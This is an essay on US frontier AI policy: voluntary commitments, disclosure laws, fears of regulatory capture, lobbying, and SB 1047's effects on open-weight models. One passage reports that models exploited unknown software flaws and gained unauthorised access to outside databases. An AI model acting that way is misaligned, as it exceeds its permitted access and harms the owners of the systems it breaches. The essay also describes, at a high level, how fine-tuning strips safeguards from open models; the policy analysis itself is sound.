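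Courts can hold a company liable even if it followed common industry practice. In 1928 two tugboats lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Their owner argued that most tugs didn't carry radios. Judge Learned Hand ruled against the owner in 1932, reasoning that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution. The *T.J. Hooper* case means that AI developers can't always protect themselves from liability by agreeing on weak safety standards.

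But negligence law can also discourage ambitious promises. If a company publishes a demanding policy and then falls short of it, plaintiffs can use the policy as evidence against it at trial, so its lawyers may prefer vague wording.

AI has already partly followed this path. California enacted SB 53 two years after Anthropic's first policy, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the law as an attempt to turn years of corporate commitments into accountability that officials can monitor and enforce. CSIS sees a consensus emerging across enacted and proposed state laws that developers should be required to implement and publish safety frameworks.

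Wildeford compares AI to aviation, where airlines' voluntary practices later became the basis for federal rules. But early aviation law and voluntary practice developed together. Congress began licensing pilots and certifying aircraft in 1926, when passenger airlines barely existed, partly because the industry wanted it to. Aviation also had decades to work out its rules, and Wildeford doubts there will be as much time for AI.

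The White House added another voluntary step in late September 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It calls for internal controls on models, independent audits and a board-level committee to review progress. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called it a start. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the commitment as a path towards a self-regulation standard but warned that other questions remained open.

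### Why some people stop at disclosure

A middle position between voluntary promises and official approval accepts a legal duty to disclose but, at least for now, no stricter rules. Its best-known source is the 2025 California report by Bommasani and colleagues. The report found that developers were opaque about how they acquired data, what safety measures they used, how they tested models before release and what happened afterwards. Buyers, researchers and legislators therefore could not judge whether the developers' claims were true. The report recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Companies would use their own expertise to manage risk and publish what they did, while outside evaluators, protected whistleblowers and a system for reporting harmful incidents would help catch false or incomplete claims.

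Disclosure requirements address the weak point in the case for waiting, because they produce the evidence that a waiting government needs. They also limit the harm from legislators' mistakes. Requiring the wrong document wastes some of companies' time on paperwork, but requiring the wrong safety test may lead officials to block a harmless model or approve a dangerous one, and companies will train their models to pass it. SB 53 kept SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but a badly chosen threshold does less damage when the law mainly requires companies to publish information.

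In October, John Bailey compared the three state laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a paper for the right-leaning American Enterprise Institute, and reached a similar view. He considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

Neither document shows that disclosure should be the end point. Bommasani and colleagues took no position on particular bills. They wanted policymakers to count modelling, experiments and history as evidence, without waiting for observed harm, and warned that early choices can shape a technology for decades. Ziosi and colleagues say outright that SB 53 should not be the last word. They note that in the year after it passed, some hypothetical risks became documented ones, as models exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. People who accepted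 disclosure in 2025 as a way to gather evidence now have to say how much evidence would justify going further. Amodei thinks there is already enough to justify outside testing with a power to block. Bailey's argument about the pace of change would still apply next year, so on its own it gives no basis for deciding when to go beyond disclosure.

### Queues and the race with China

David Sacks objects to requiring approval at all. In August 2026 he called Amodei's proposed regime "a DMV for AI", after the state motor vehicle departments that Americans associate with long waits. Kahn reports that Sacks predicted models would be held up waiting for testing and approval, and that the United States would handicap itself because China would not adopt the same constraints. In June he had estimated the American lead over China at six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns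 US could lose AI race to China*).

The United States would lose more of that lead to reviews if a queue formed. If every review takes 30 days, and developers can keep training in the meantime, each model comes out 30 days late. The United States then loses a single month of its lead, however many models it releases. But if an agency can test 10 models a year and developers submit 12, the backlog grows by two models a year, which adds about 2.4 months to the wait each year. At that rate, a six-month lead would disappear in two and a half years. Sacks's argument is therefore strong against an understaffed agency but fairly weak against one with enough testers and a fixed deadline.

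Developers already accept short delays for safety. OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and some of its largest training runs were still on hold in mid-August. These pauses suggest that a delay of a few weeks would not necessarily ruin a leading developer. They don't show that a mandatory review would be harmless, because OpenAI chose when to stop and resume.

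*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes how the US government caused two of the most capable American models to go offline worldwide for 18 days in June 2026. Kahn mentions a temporary restriction that month on foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5, which helped prompt the British government to study the effects of losing access to American models. Opponents of regulation can fairly cite such a shutdown as a warning about government power. But it happened without any federal licensing law for frontier models. A statute could at least specify the grounds for stopping a model, a deadline and a right of appeal.

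China also regulates AI. Kahn points out that its rules on labelling data and identifying AI-generated content are stricter than American ones. Since August 2023, China has also required companies to complete a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before offering many generative AI services to the public. Officials there are mainly concerned with political content, so Sacks is right that Chinese companies don't face the catastrophe tests that Amodei wants. But officials can still delay their launches, and the companies have remained close competitors. Kahn adds that the United States won the Cold War while strictly regulating nuclear material. That comparison is weaker because the government's own weapons plants largely supervised themselves.

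Some safety rules could protect the American lead. A rival that steals a model's weights gets the result of the training without paying for it, so a requirement to guard the weights serves both safety and the American lead. The argument about competition with China is strongest against rules that slow development, and much weaker against rules on security or disclosure.

### Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan on institutions

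Researchers who do not oppose regulation in general make a different argument for looking beyond the frontier developers. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a non-profit research group in November. Bommasani was a lead writer of the California report. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, that AI is a transformative technology comparable to electricity or the internet, not a separate species with its own plans.

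Kapoor and colleagues sort opinions on AI by how seriously people take its power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles between a capable model and an effect on the world. Many AI executives take the power seriously but not the obstacles, since they expect superintelligence to overcome them. Kapoor and colleagues find the same assumption among some of the industry's fiercest critics, who focus on slowing capabilities as the main way to keep people safe. A third group recognizes the obstacles but wants to preserve existing professions and procedures. The "missing quadrant" consists of people who take both the technology and the obstacles seriously.

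Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. An AI system might discover drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years. Enthusiasts tend to ignore the trials, and sceptics tend to end the discussion there. Kapoor and colleagues would ask how regulators could test drugs faster without losing the protection that trials give.

Their position differs from simple opposition to regulation. They regard institutions as a source of stability that needs serious reform, and they accept that slowing change can provide valuable time. They also take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to test for it. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced in open-ended research. They want a broad set of defences, of which aligning the models is only one. They consider resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected of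 these defences. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so controls on a few leading developers could not provide all the protection.

Resilience might mean repairing software flaws in hospitals more quickly, or checking orders for synthetic DNA before companies ship them. Such measures would help no matter which developer's model an attacker used. But many would need public money or new laws, and a duty to screen DNA orders is a binding rule on another industry.

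The emphasis on obstacles is more persuasive for benefits than for harms. A hospital has to buy software, retrain staff and satisfy regulators before AI improves its care. A criminal who wants to break into the hospital's network can skip all of that. Attackers face other obstacles, such as obtaining laboratory materials or moving stolen money. But if institutions change slowly, they will also be slow to build the defences that Kapoor and colleagues want, and restraint by developers will matter a great deal in the meantime.

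### When a promise becomes expensive

A voluntary framework protects people only if companies follow it even when doing so is against their interests. Suppose keeping a promise would cost a company *k*, for example in sales lost by delaying a model. If the company breaks the promise, outsiders find out with probability *p*. If they do, the company loses *L* through departing customers and staff, lawsuits, or tougher regulation. A company that cares only about money will keep its promise when *k* is less than *p* × *L*. If a delay would cost $100 million and the chance of discovery is one in two, the loss on discovery has to exceed $200 million for the company to keep its promise.

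Competition raises *k*, often at the worst time, because a delay hurts a developer most when a rival is about to release something similar. In 2018, after protests by its employees, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It withdrew the promise in 2025, citing competition among its reasons. Wildeford accepts that the change may have been justified, and flexibility is supposed to be an advantage of voluntary commitments. But the company alone decided when the promise had become too burdensome. Frontier developers have a mixed record of keeping their safety promises.

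Disclosure laws and whistleblower protection raise *p*, which helps explain why many people who otherwise prefer voluntary frameworks accept them. Liability raises *L*. Sacks wants product liability, rather than an approval regime, to discipline AI companies, and the European Union's strict liability rules start on December 9, 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). So even one of the best-known opponents of approval relies on courts that can make companies pay, though bankruptcy and irreversible harm limit what courts can do. Companies have begun to take the threat seriously. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face incident.

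The September accord has no enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding". One deterrent to breaking such a promise is the chance that Congress will respond with a stricter law. Trump's opposition to federal legislation makes that response less likely, so the accord relies more on customers, employees and the courts to discourage violations.

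## The case that safety rules entrench large companies

Large developers can usually obey a safety rule more easily than small ones, so even a well-designed rule may protect the companies that legislators meant to restrain. Critics call this effect entrenchment and refer to the established companies it helps as incumbents. Some supporters of regulation share this worry. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, published in the left-leaning New Republic, Noah (2026) argues that AI needs regulating but that Anthropic and OpenAI should not be left to supply the solution.

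### A cost that does not shrink with the company

Some compliance costs depend little on a developer's size. A company with one model needs a written safety framework, a lawyer to check it and a channel for reporting incidents, just as a company with ten models does. In an illustrative example, a rule costs every developer $5 million a year, and each developer earns five times its annual spending if its model succeeds and nothing if it fails.

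| | Large developer | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Annual spending | $5 billion | $50 million |
| Compliance cost as a share of spending | 0.1% | 10% |
| Earnings if the model succeeds | $25 billion | $250 million |
| Chance of success needed to break even, without the rule | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of success needed to break even, with the rule | 20.02% | 22% |

Investors who go by expected profit will back a company if its chance of success exceeds its costs divided by what it would earn if it succeeded. The rule raises that threshold for the newcomer from 20 percent ($50 million/$250 million) to 22 percent ($55 million/$250 million), so it stops newcomers whose chances lie between the two. A start-up with a 30 percent chance still goes ahead, though its expected profit falls from $25 million to $20 million. But a start-up that cannot raise the extra $5 million has to drop out, however good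 its prospects are.

If the law exempts developers that spend $500 million a year or less, the newcomer pays nothing and again needs a 20 percent chance, while the large developer still pays. By the time the newcomer is large enough to be covered, the $5 million compliance cost is only 1 percent of its spending. The heaviest burden on any covered company, as a share of spending, is the compliance cost divided by the threshold, so a legislature that wants to keep the burden below 1 percent must set the threshold at more than 100 times the cost. The exemption gives a company just below the threshold some reason to stop growing, but $5 million is a weak incentive for a company of that size. A greater danger is that a small, exempt developer might build a harmful model.

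A mandatory review can burden the newcomer and the large developer more evenly than a reporting requirement does, unless the newcomer runs out of cash while it waits. If each must wait a month and keeps paying its staff and computing bills, the delay costs the newcomer about $4.2 million and the large developer about $417 million, a twelfth of annual spending in both cases.

The fixed-cost argument is strongest against rules that reach small developers. It is weak at the frontier, because competing there already takes billions of dollars. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, notes that the price and scarcity of advanced chips exclude most start-ups before they have to think about compliance. The argument would be stronger at the frontier if compliance cost hundreds of millions of dollars instead of $5 million.

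### How a company can profit from a rule that costs it money

An incumbent may benefit from a rule. In 1983 the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described a strategy they called raising rivals' costs, in which a company accepts a higher cost for itself because its competitors suffer more.

Suppose an AI service sells for $100 a year because that is what it costs the smaller suppliers to provide it. An incumbent with lower costs charges the same price and has 10 million customers. A new rule adds $2 per customer to the incumbent's costs and $10 to the smaller suppliers'. The smaller suppliers must now charge $110, and the incumbent can raise its price to match. If its customers stay, the incumbent collects another $100 million, spends $20 million on compliance and ends up $80 million ahead.

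The incumbent gains only if the price rises by more than its own costs do, which depends on who sets the price. If a supplier not subject to the law still offers a comparable service for $100, the incumbent cannot raise its price, and the rule costs it $20 million. Chinese developers that publish their models' weights could be such suppliers. The strategy therefore works best in a market where every serious competitor is subject to the same law.

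Small American coal operators thought they faced this strategy in the 1950s. They alleged that the miners' union and the largest coal companies had agreed to impose the same high wages on every mine. The large mines had more machinery and fewer workers per ton, so high wages raised their costs less. In 1965, the Supreme Court ruled in *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* that such an agreement could break antitrust law. The economist Oliver Williamson later explained how it could be profitable.

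A company that lobbies for regulation may have a better motive than raising its rivals' costs, which benefits it at the expense of those rivals and its own customers. It may want a rule that helps its rivals too, as in the prisoner's dilemma between two developers, where a fine for carelessness left both better off. If the smaller companies that a rule would cover also want it, that is some evidence of the better motive.

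### Capture, from Stigler to his critics

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry", which then benefits from it. A government can do things for companies that they cannot do for themselves, such as keeping out new competitors or fixing prices.

Companies tend to win these contests because each of them has more at stake than any single voter. If a rule takes $1 a year from each of 100 million customers and gives it to one company, no customer has much reason to fight it, but the company could spend tens of millions of dollars on lobbying and still profit. Mancur Olson described this advantage of small, organised groups in 1965.

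Stigler's examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled fares and decided which airlines could fly which routes. *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), an opinion column in The Alpena News, uses the same example to argue against AI regulation, saying that in 40 years the board never approved a new trunk carrier (a major long-distance airline). But a different agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, certified aircraft as safe. An AI regulator that only tested models would be less useful to an incumbent than one that decided how many developers the country needed.

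Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, extends Stigler's argument to new technology. He describes a recurring sequence, from the printing press to ChatGPT, in which people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then pass laws that protect incumbents and discourage experiments. He expects Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to constrain them, partly because regulators lack expertise and turn to the industry for guidance. He would rely instead on general law, such as negligence and fraud, which courts apply to everyone. That would make it harder to write a rule around one company's needs, but lawsuits also have fixed costs, and Google can afford years of litigation more easily than a start-up can.

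Later events fit Stigler's theory poorly. Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978 over the objections of most large carriers, and the board closed a few years later. During the 1970s Congress also passed environmental and workplace-safety laws that the affected industries had fought. In 1976 Sam Peltzman, Stigler's colleague at Chicago, revised the theory so that politicians also weigh the votes of consumers, which means an industry rarely gets everything it wants. James Q. Wilson, a political scientist, added that the outcome depends on who bears the costs and who benefits. When a rule would cost a few companies a lot and help everyone a little, the companies have the stronger reason to organise, and they oppose the rule. Safety rules for frontier AI fit that description better than airline route regulation did.

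Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argued in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that scholars diagnosed capture too easily, often only because a company had benefited. They wanted scholars to provide evidence of what policy would serve the public, and to show that the actual policy had moved away from it towards the industry's interest and that the industry had deliberately helped to cause the shift.

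Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked for federal regulators, explained in 1983 why some of these rules have sincere supporters. Baptists in the American South wanted the law to close liquor stores on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers wanted the same law because they could sell illegal liquor while the stores were closed. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for a law that also benefited the bootleggers. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies, applied the comparison to AI in 2023, casting people who fear catastrophe as Baptists and executives who want protection from competitors as bootleggers.

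Yandle's account gives a reason to read the details of a law even if the Baptists are right about drinking, because the bootleggers may care most about those details. After Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977, for instance, new coal-fired power stations had to remove a percentage of the sulphur from their emissions even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Environmentalists wanted cleaner air, and eastern mining interests wanted to keep selling high-sulphur coal. A plain limit on emissions would have let power stations comply by switching to cleaner western coal, often at a lower cost.

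### Sacks, Amodei and Gomez

The dispute between Sacks and Amodei over regulatory capture intensified in August 2026 after a remark on *All-In*, a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. According to Kahn, the investor Gavin Baker said he had heard from people he trusted that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks called the alleged remark hubristic and repeated his charge that Anthropic was using fear of AI to win regulation that only Anthropic could easily comply with, which would eliminate start-ups and open-source models as competitors.

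Amodei replied that Silicon Valley libertarians tend to assume all regulation ends in capture, while people elsewhere tend to see it as a check on corporate power. He said who is right depends on what a regulation contains, and that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He agreed that AI concentrates economic power, but attributed this to the computing power that developers need. He argued that open models are only a partial remedy because running them also takes computing power. Sacks answered that he thinks frontier AI is too powerful to centralise, while Amodei thinks it is "too powerful to distribute".

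Kahn takes Amodei's side and points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants even though all of them must obey food-safety rules. Big chains probably comply more cheaply, but diners still have plenty of choice. The example shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but it is weaker evidence about frontier AI, where so few companies compete that losing one would matter.

In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, accepted in the company's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* that AI needs guardrails, but asked who should write them. He accused the leading American laboratories of seeking relief from competition law so that they could dictate terms to everyone else, and called the result a cartel. Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety discussions, and four consumers have since sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google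 over an alleged agreement to slow AI, according to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026).

Gomez's main precedent is the credit-rating industry. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission gave official status to the ratings of three firms without publishing criteria for how others could qualify. Companies that issued bonds paid these firms to rate the bonds. Gomez notes that there were still only three recognised firms 25 years later, and that they later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. The commission had recognised several other firms in the meantime, but mergers brought the number back to three.

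The rating-agency precedent applies to Anthropic's plans for outside testing. The company's October draft bill would let laboratories pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department. A rating agency's fee did not formally depend on its grade either, but an issuer could take its next bond to a more generous agency. Gomez has interests of his own, since Cohere sells models to banks, telecommunications companies and defence ministries. It also competes with the laboratories he criticises, but that doesn't affect the history, which anyone can check.

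### What the exemptions answer

Amodei's best reply to Sacks is that many of the regulations Anthropic has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low training costs, or apply only to the most capable models. California's SB 53, which Anthropic backed, reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Kahn cites a report that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year by August, so a competitor could reach about 1/130th of that revenue before those duties applied. OpenAI's September proposal would also exempt start-ups.

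Academic proposals follow the same pattern. In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) borrows from the bank rules that followed the 2008 crisis and proposes scaling each developer's duties to its models' capabilities and its importance to the rest of the industry. Small and open-source projects would avoid heavy compliance requirements, while laboratories designated "systemically important" would face the strictest ones.

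Because of these exemptions, the claim that only Anthropic could comply is largely wrong, though medium-sized challengers would still have a small disadvantage. A company with $600 million in revenue would spend about 0.8 percent of it on a $5 million compliance programme, while Anthropic would spend less than 0.01 percent. The exemptions do not resolve Gomez's objection, because an exempt company that grows large enough will have to meet standards that its largest competitors helped to write.

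Exemptions also matter less for rules that would slow the frontier down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed five principles for federal law:

- risk assessments;
- testing and audits;
- outside evaluators embedded in the companies;
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement;
- "pacing", meaning control over how quickly the frontier advances.

How the last two affect competition depends on their design. Suppose the leading company's best model scores 100 on some measure of capability and a challenger's scores 60. If the law bars every company from exceeding 110 for a year, the leader soon has to stop and the challenger can catch up. If the law lets each company improve by at most 10 percent, the leader reaches 110 and the challenger 66, so the gap grows from 40 points to 44. A limit on each company's growth would therefore protect Anthropic's lead,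 whereas a cap on capability would hurt it.

Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He also writes that a company is better able to move the industry towards safer practices when it is ahead. If he believes that, a rule that preserved Anthropic's lead would serve both its commercial interest and its idea of safety, and outsiders could not tell from its lobbying which one it was pursuing.

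### Large companies on the other side

Several large companies don't want safety rules, which they should want if the rules reliably protected them. Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025, and later that year set up political groups to support state candidates who favour light regulation. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said in December 2025 that separate regulation by each state would bring the industry to a halt. Both companies did sign the White House's voluntary commitment in September 2026.

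Their opposition is as self-interested as Anthropic's support. Nvidia sells chips to nearly every developer and would lose sales if they trained fewer or smaller models. Meta has released models for anyone to download, which some safety rules could make harder. In July 2026, Huang wrote an open letter supporting such models. *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the industry's biggest companies, apart from Anthropic, signed it. The letter did not oppose safety rules as such, but Cohere signed it alongside companies many times its size, so a company's business model may predict its politics better than its size does.

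OpenAI nearly doubled its federal lobbying spending to $2.22 million in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic nearly tripled its own to $3.53 million, while Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million (digi.no, *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of Financial Times reporting). Anthropic alone outspent Nvidia in the second quarter (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*). Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, more than any other large technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). These totals cover all of a company's lobbying, including on data centres and export controls, so they do not measure pressure for or against safety rules.

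Election spending is much larger and easier to sort by side. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million given by AI companies, executives and investors to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections. That total includes donors on opposing sides. Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026) reports that one network, Leading the Future, set out to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who proposed them. Its money came largely from an OpenAI executive and investors in OpenAI. The rival network, Public First, supports regulation and has received money from Anthropic.

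The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to an analysis by The Intercept cited in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). They spent $21.3 million of that on a single New York congressional race, to help or defeat Alex Bores, who wrote the state's RAISE Act. Bores lost in June. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans with support from AI groups lost in November, and that Public First called the result "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that in the races where cryptocurrency and AI industry money could have made a difference, most of it backed losing candidates.

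OpenAI asks for mandatory federal rules, yet one of its executives has helped pay for a campaign against state rules. The company may sincerely prefer one national law to 50 different state laws, or it may be asking for a national law that it does not expect Congress to pass and benefiting from having no strict law in the meantime. Its public statements are consistent with both explanations.

### Capture that leaves the rules weak

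Sacks uses "capture" to mean rules that are too strict for small companies. An industry can also capture policy by keeping rules weak or preventing them, and experts on AI policy used to worry more about this. Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 of them for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The interviewees mainly feared that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies steer officials towards some problems and away from others. Thirteen mentioned lobbying and other direct advocacy, ten mentioned the industry's influence over academic research, and nine mentioned its control of the information that officials receive. The interviews took place before the current election spending began, and the study did not measure whether any of these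 methods had changed a law.

California's SB 1047 comes closer to the evidence Carpenter and Moss asked for. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, Newsom vetoed it, and the law he later signed was lighter. The industry wanted this change and worked for it. It is harder to show that the public lost by it, because many independent researchers also thought SB 1047 was badly drafted.

Critics see the same danger in Anthropic's October draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft would have let the government block a model only in cases of imminent catastrophe, and it would have displaced some state laws. Sunil (2026), in *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*, reported that in June Anthropic had urged Congress not to displace state laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal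 one. Anthropic said the draft represented the proposals it had been advocating since then. Hashim worries that a weak law could use up Congress's interest in the subject and rule out a stronger one for years.

Sacks and Hashim thus accuse the same company of wanting rules that are too strong and too weak. Both could be right about different provisions, since a company might favor costly paperwork that burdens its rivals but oppose a regulator that could block its own models. But Anthropic has not captured federal policy in either sense so far. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside the company, and Congress has not passed a frontier safety law. That may change after Democrats take control of both chambers in January. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*,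 expects the shift in control to alter the prospects for legislation.

### When a company and the public both gain

A rule that benefits a company can still be a good rule. DuPont, the world's largest maker of ozone-depleting CFCs, resisted restrictions on them for years. In 1986, while looking for substitutes to sell, it came out in favour of international limits. The resulting treaty, the Montreal Protocol, helped DuPont's new products and is also the reason the ozone layer is recovering.

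In the subscription example, the incumbent's customers pay $100 million more, of which $20 million covers compliance and $80 million becomes profit. The $80 million is a transfer from customers to the company, which may be unfair but doesn't use up anything of value. If the rule prevents accidents that would have cost the public $300 million a year on average, people are better off overall even after paying the higher price. But customers pay the same extra $100 million if the rule prevents no accidents, and then they get no safety benefit in return.

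Legislators can look for a version of a safety rule that prevents the same accidents but gives incumbents less of an advantage. They could exempt developers whose models pose little danger, pay for small companies' tests with public funds, or let any qualified evaluator register so that the leading laboratories cannot choose who examines their rivals. These changes would remove most of the rule's protection against competitors, so an incumbent that wanted only safety would have little reason to object to them.

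## What rules for frontier models do to open-weight models and outside research

Fixed compliance costs hurt small developers whatever they build, but some safety duties are hard for open-weight developers of any size to meet. Meta can afford the lawyers it needs, but it cannot recall model weights that thousands of people have copied, see how people use their copies, or stop them from removing the safeguards with further training.

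In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) distinguishes open-weight models from open-source models, whose developers also release the training data and code. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI publish weights, while the non-profit Ai2 also publishes its data and code. The dispute over safety rules is mainly about weights, because anyone who has them can run the model without its developer's knowledge.

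### Which duties an open release can meet

| Duty | Can an open-weight developer meet it? |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Yes, as easily as a closed developer |
| Test before release | Yes, but the tests should include versions without safeguards |
| Secure the weights | Only until it publishes them |
| Monitor use | Only on its own servers |
| Shut the model down | Only on its own servers |
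| Answer for modified versions | In part: it can test likely changes but cannot prevent them |

Developers can test an open-weight model, but they may have fewer ways to respond to the results. The filters that Anthropic added to Claude Opus 4 run on Anthropic's own servers. An open-weight developer with the same test result could publish a filter alongside the model, but users could leave it out. The same model might therefore be safe enough to offer as a service but too dangerous to release with open weights.

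Developers can instead try to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by removing text relevant to biological weapons from the training data. Their models resisted attempts to teach them the material with up to 300 million tokens of further training. But the models could still use dangerous information that a user put in the prompt, and they were far smaller than frontier models.

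### What SB 1047 required

These difficulties arise in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a vetoed bill by Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the largest models to secure them, build in the ability to shut them down, and publish a safety protocol before training began. Before release, developers would have had to assess whether the model could cause or "materially enable" a critical harm. That meant mass casualties from weapons such as pathogens, or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from crimes a model committed with little human oversight. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

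The bill also called for yearly outside audits and for incident reports within 72 hours. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training computation, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the first penalty could reach $10 million, plus damages.

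### The kill switch

The shutdown duty caused the most alarm. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, warned that a "kill switch" would devastate open-source development because programmers would hesitate to build on software that someone might delete (Li (2024), in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*). Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* quotes law professor Mark Lemley as saying that open developers could not track changes to their code or ensure that an off switch worked.

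Early drafts exempted some copies outside the developer's control, but the California Chamber of Commerce found the wording needlessly hard to interpret. In June 2024, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) proposed a simpler definition that required a developer to be able to shut down only the copies it controlled. The final bill applied the same limit to the original model. Li's essay appeared in August, after the June change. Marcus replied in *Dear Fei-Fei* that the requirement no longer applied to open models once they had left the developer's control.

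The shutdown requirement could still affect academics and start-ups indirectly, because a cloud company had to be able to cut off a customer who rented enough computing power to train a covered model, even if the customer was only running models. Few academics or start-ups rent on that scale. CSIS found no shutdown duty in the later bills from California, Illinois, Michigan and New York, so this objection largely no longer applies to American state law.

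### Who answers for a modified copy

The rule on modified versions was a more serious problem. People can remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on additional data. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* noted that Meta trained its Llama models to refuse requests for help with bombs and cyberattacks, but probably could not stop someone from downloading one and undoing that training. An early version of SB 1047 nonetheless required "reasonable assurance" that modified copies would also be safe.

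The bill transferred responsibility from the original developer to someone who modified the model only if that person used at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 30 percent of the 10²⁶ FLOP that brought a model under the bill. The Assembly committee's staff doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety through so much retraining. They cited leaked and possibly unreliable figures that put GPT-4's training at 13 trillion tokens, and OpenAI's guidance that 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens, begin to change a model's behaviour. On these figures, someone could start to change such a model with one 65-millionth of its original training, and could use nearly 20 million times that amount before the bill held them responsible.

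Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), three organisations that build or host open software, compared the duty to asking the maker of a word processor to guarantee that nobody would use it to write a ransom note. The comparison works for a model that gives a criminal ordinary help, but less well for one that provides an ability the criminal could not otherwise get.

A week later, Wiener amended the bill again. According to Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for one of the bill's sponsors, the changes did three things for open developers:

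- anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning had no obligations;
- "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law, replaced "reasonable assurance";
- the original developer was liable only if its model had materially helped the wrongdoer.

Read literally, the final wording's definition of a modified version oddly left out copies fine-tuned for $10 million or less. That would exclude almost any copy fine-tuned to strip its safeguards. The original developer would probably still have had to consider those copies, because its protocol had to explain how its tests dealt with later modifications, and because it was responsible for harm that the original model materially enabled.

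The amendments to SB 1047 protected people who build on open models better than they protected the companies that publish them. If a model became dangerous once its safeguards were removed, its developer might have had to keep the weights private. Opponents feared this would happen often. R Street Institute's *Coalition letter on California bill SB 1047* said an earlier version would gradually phase out open-source AI near the frontier. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported fears that Meta would close its models to avoid liability, leaving no models for start-ups that could not afford to train their own.

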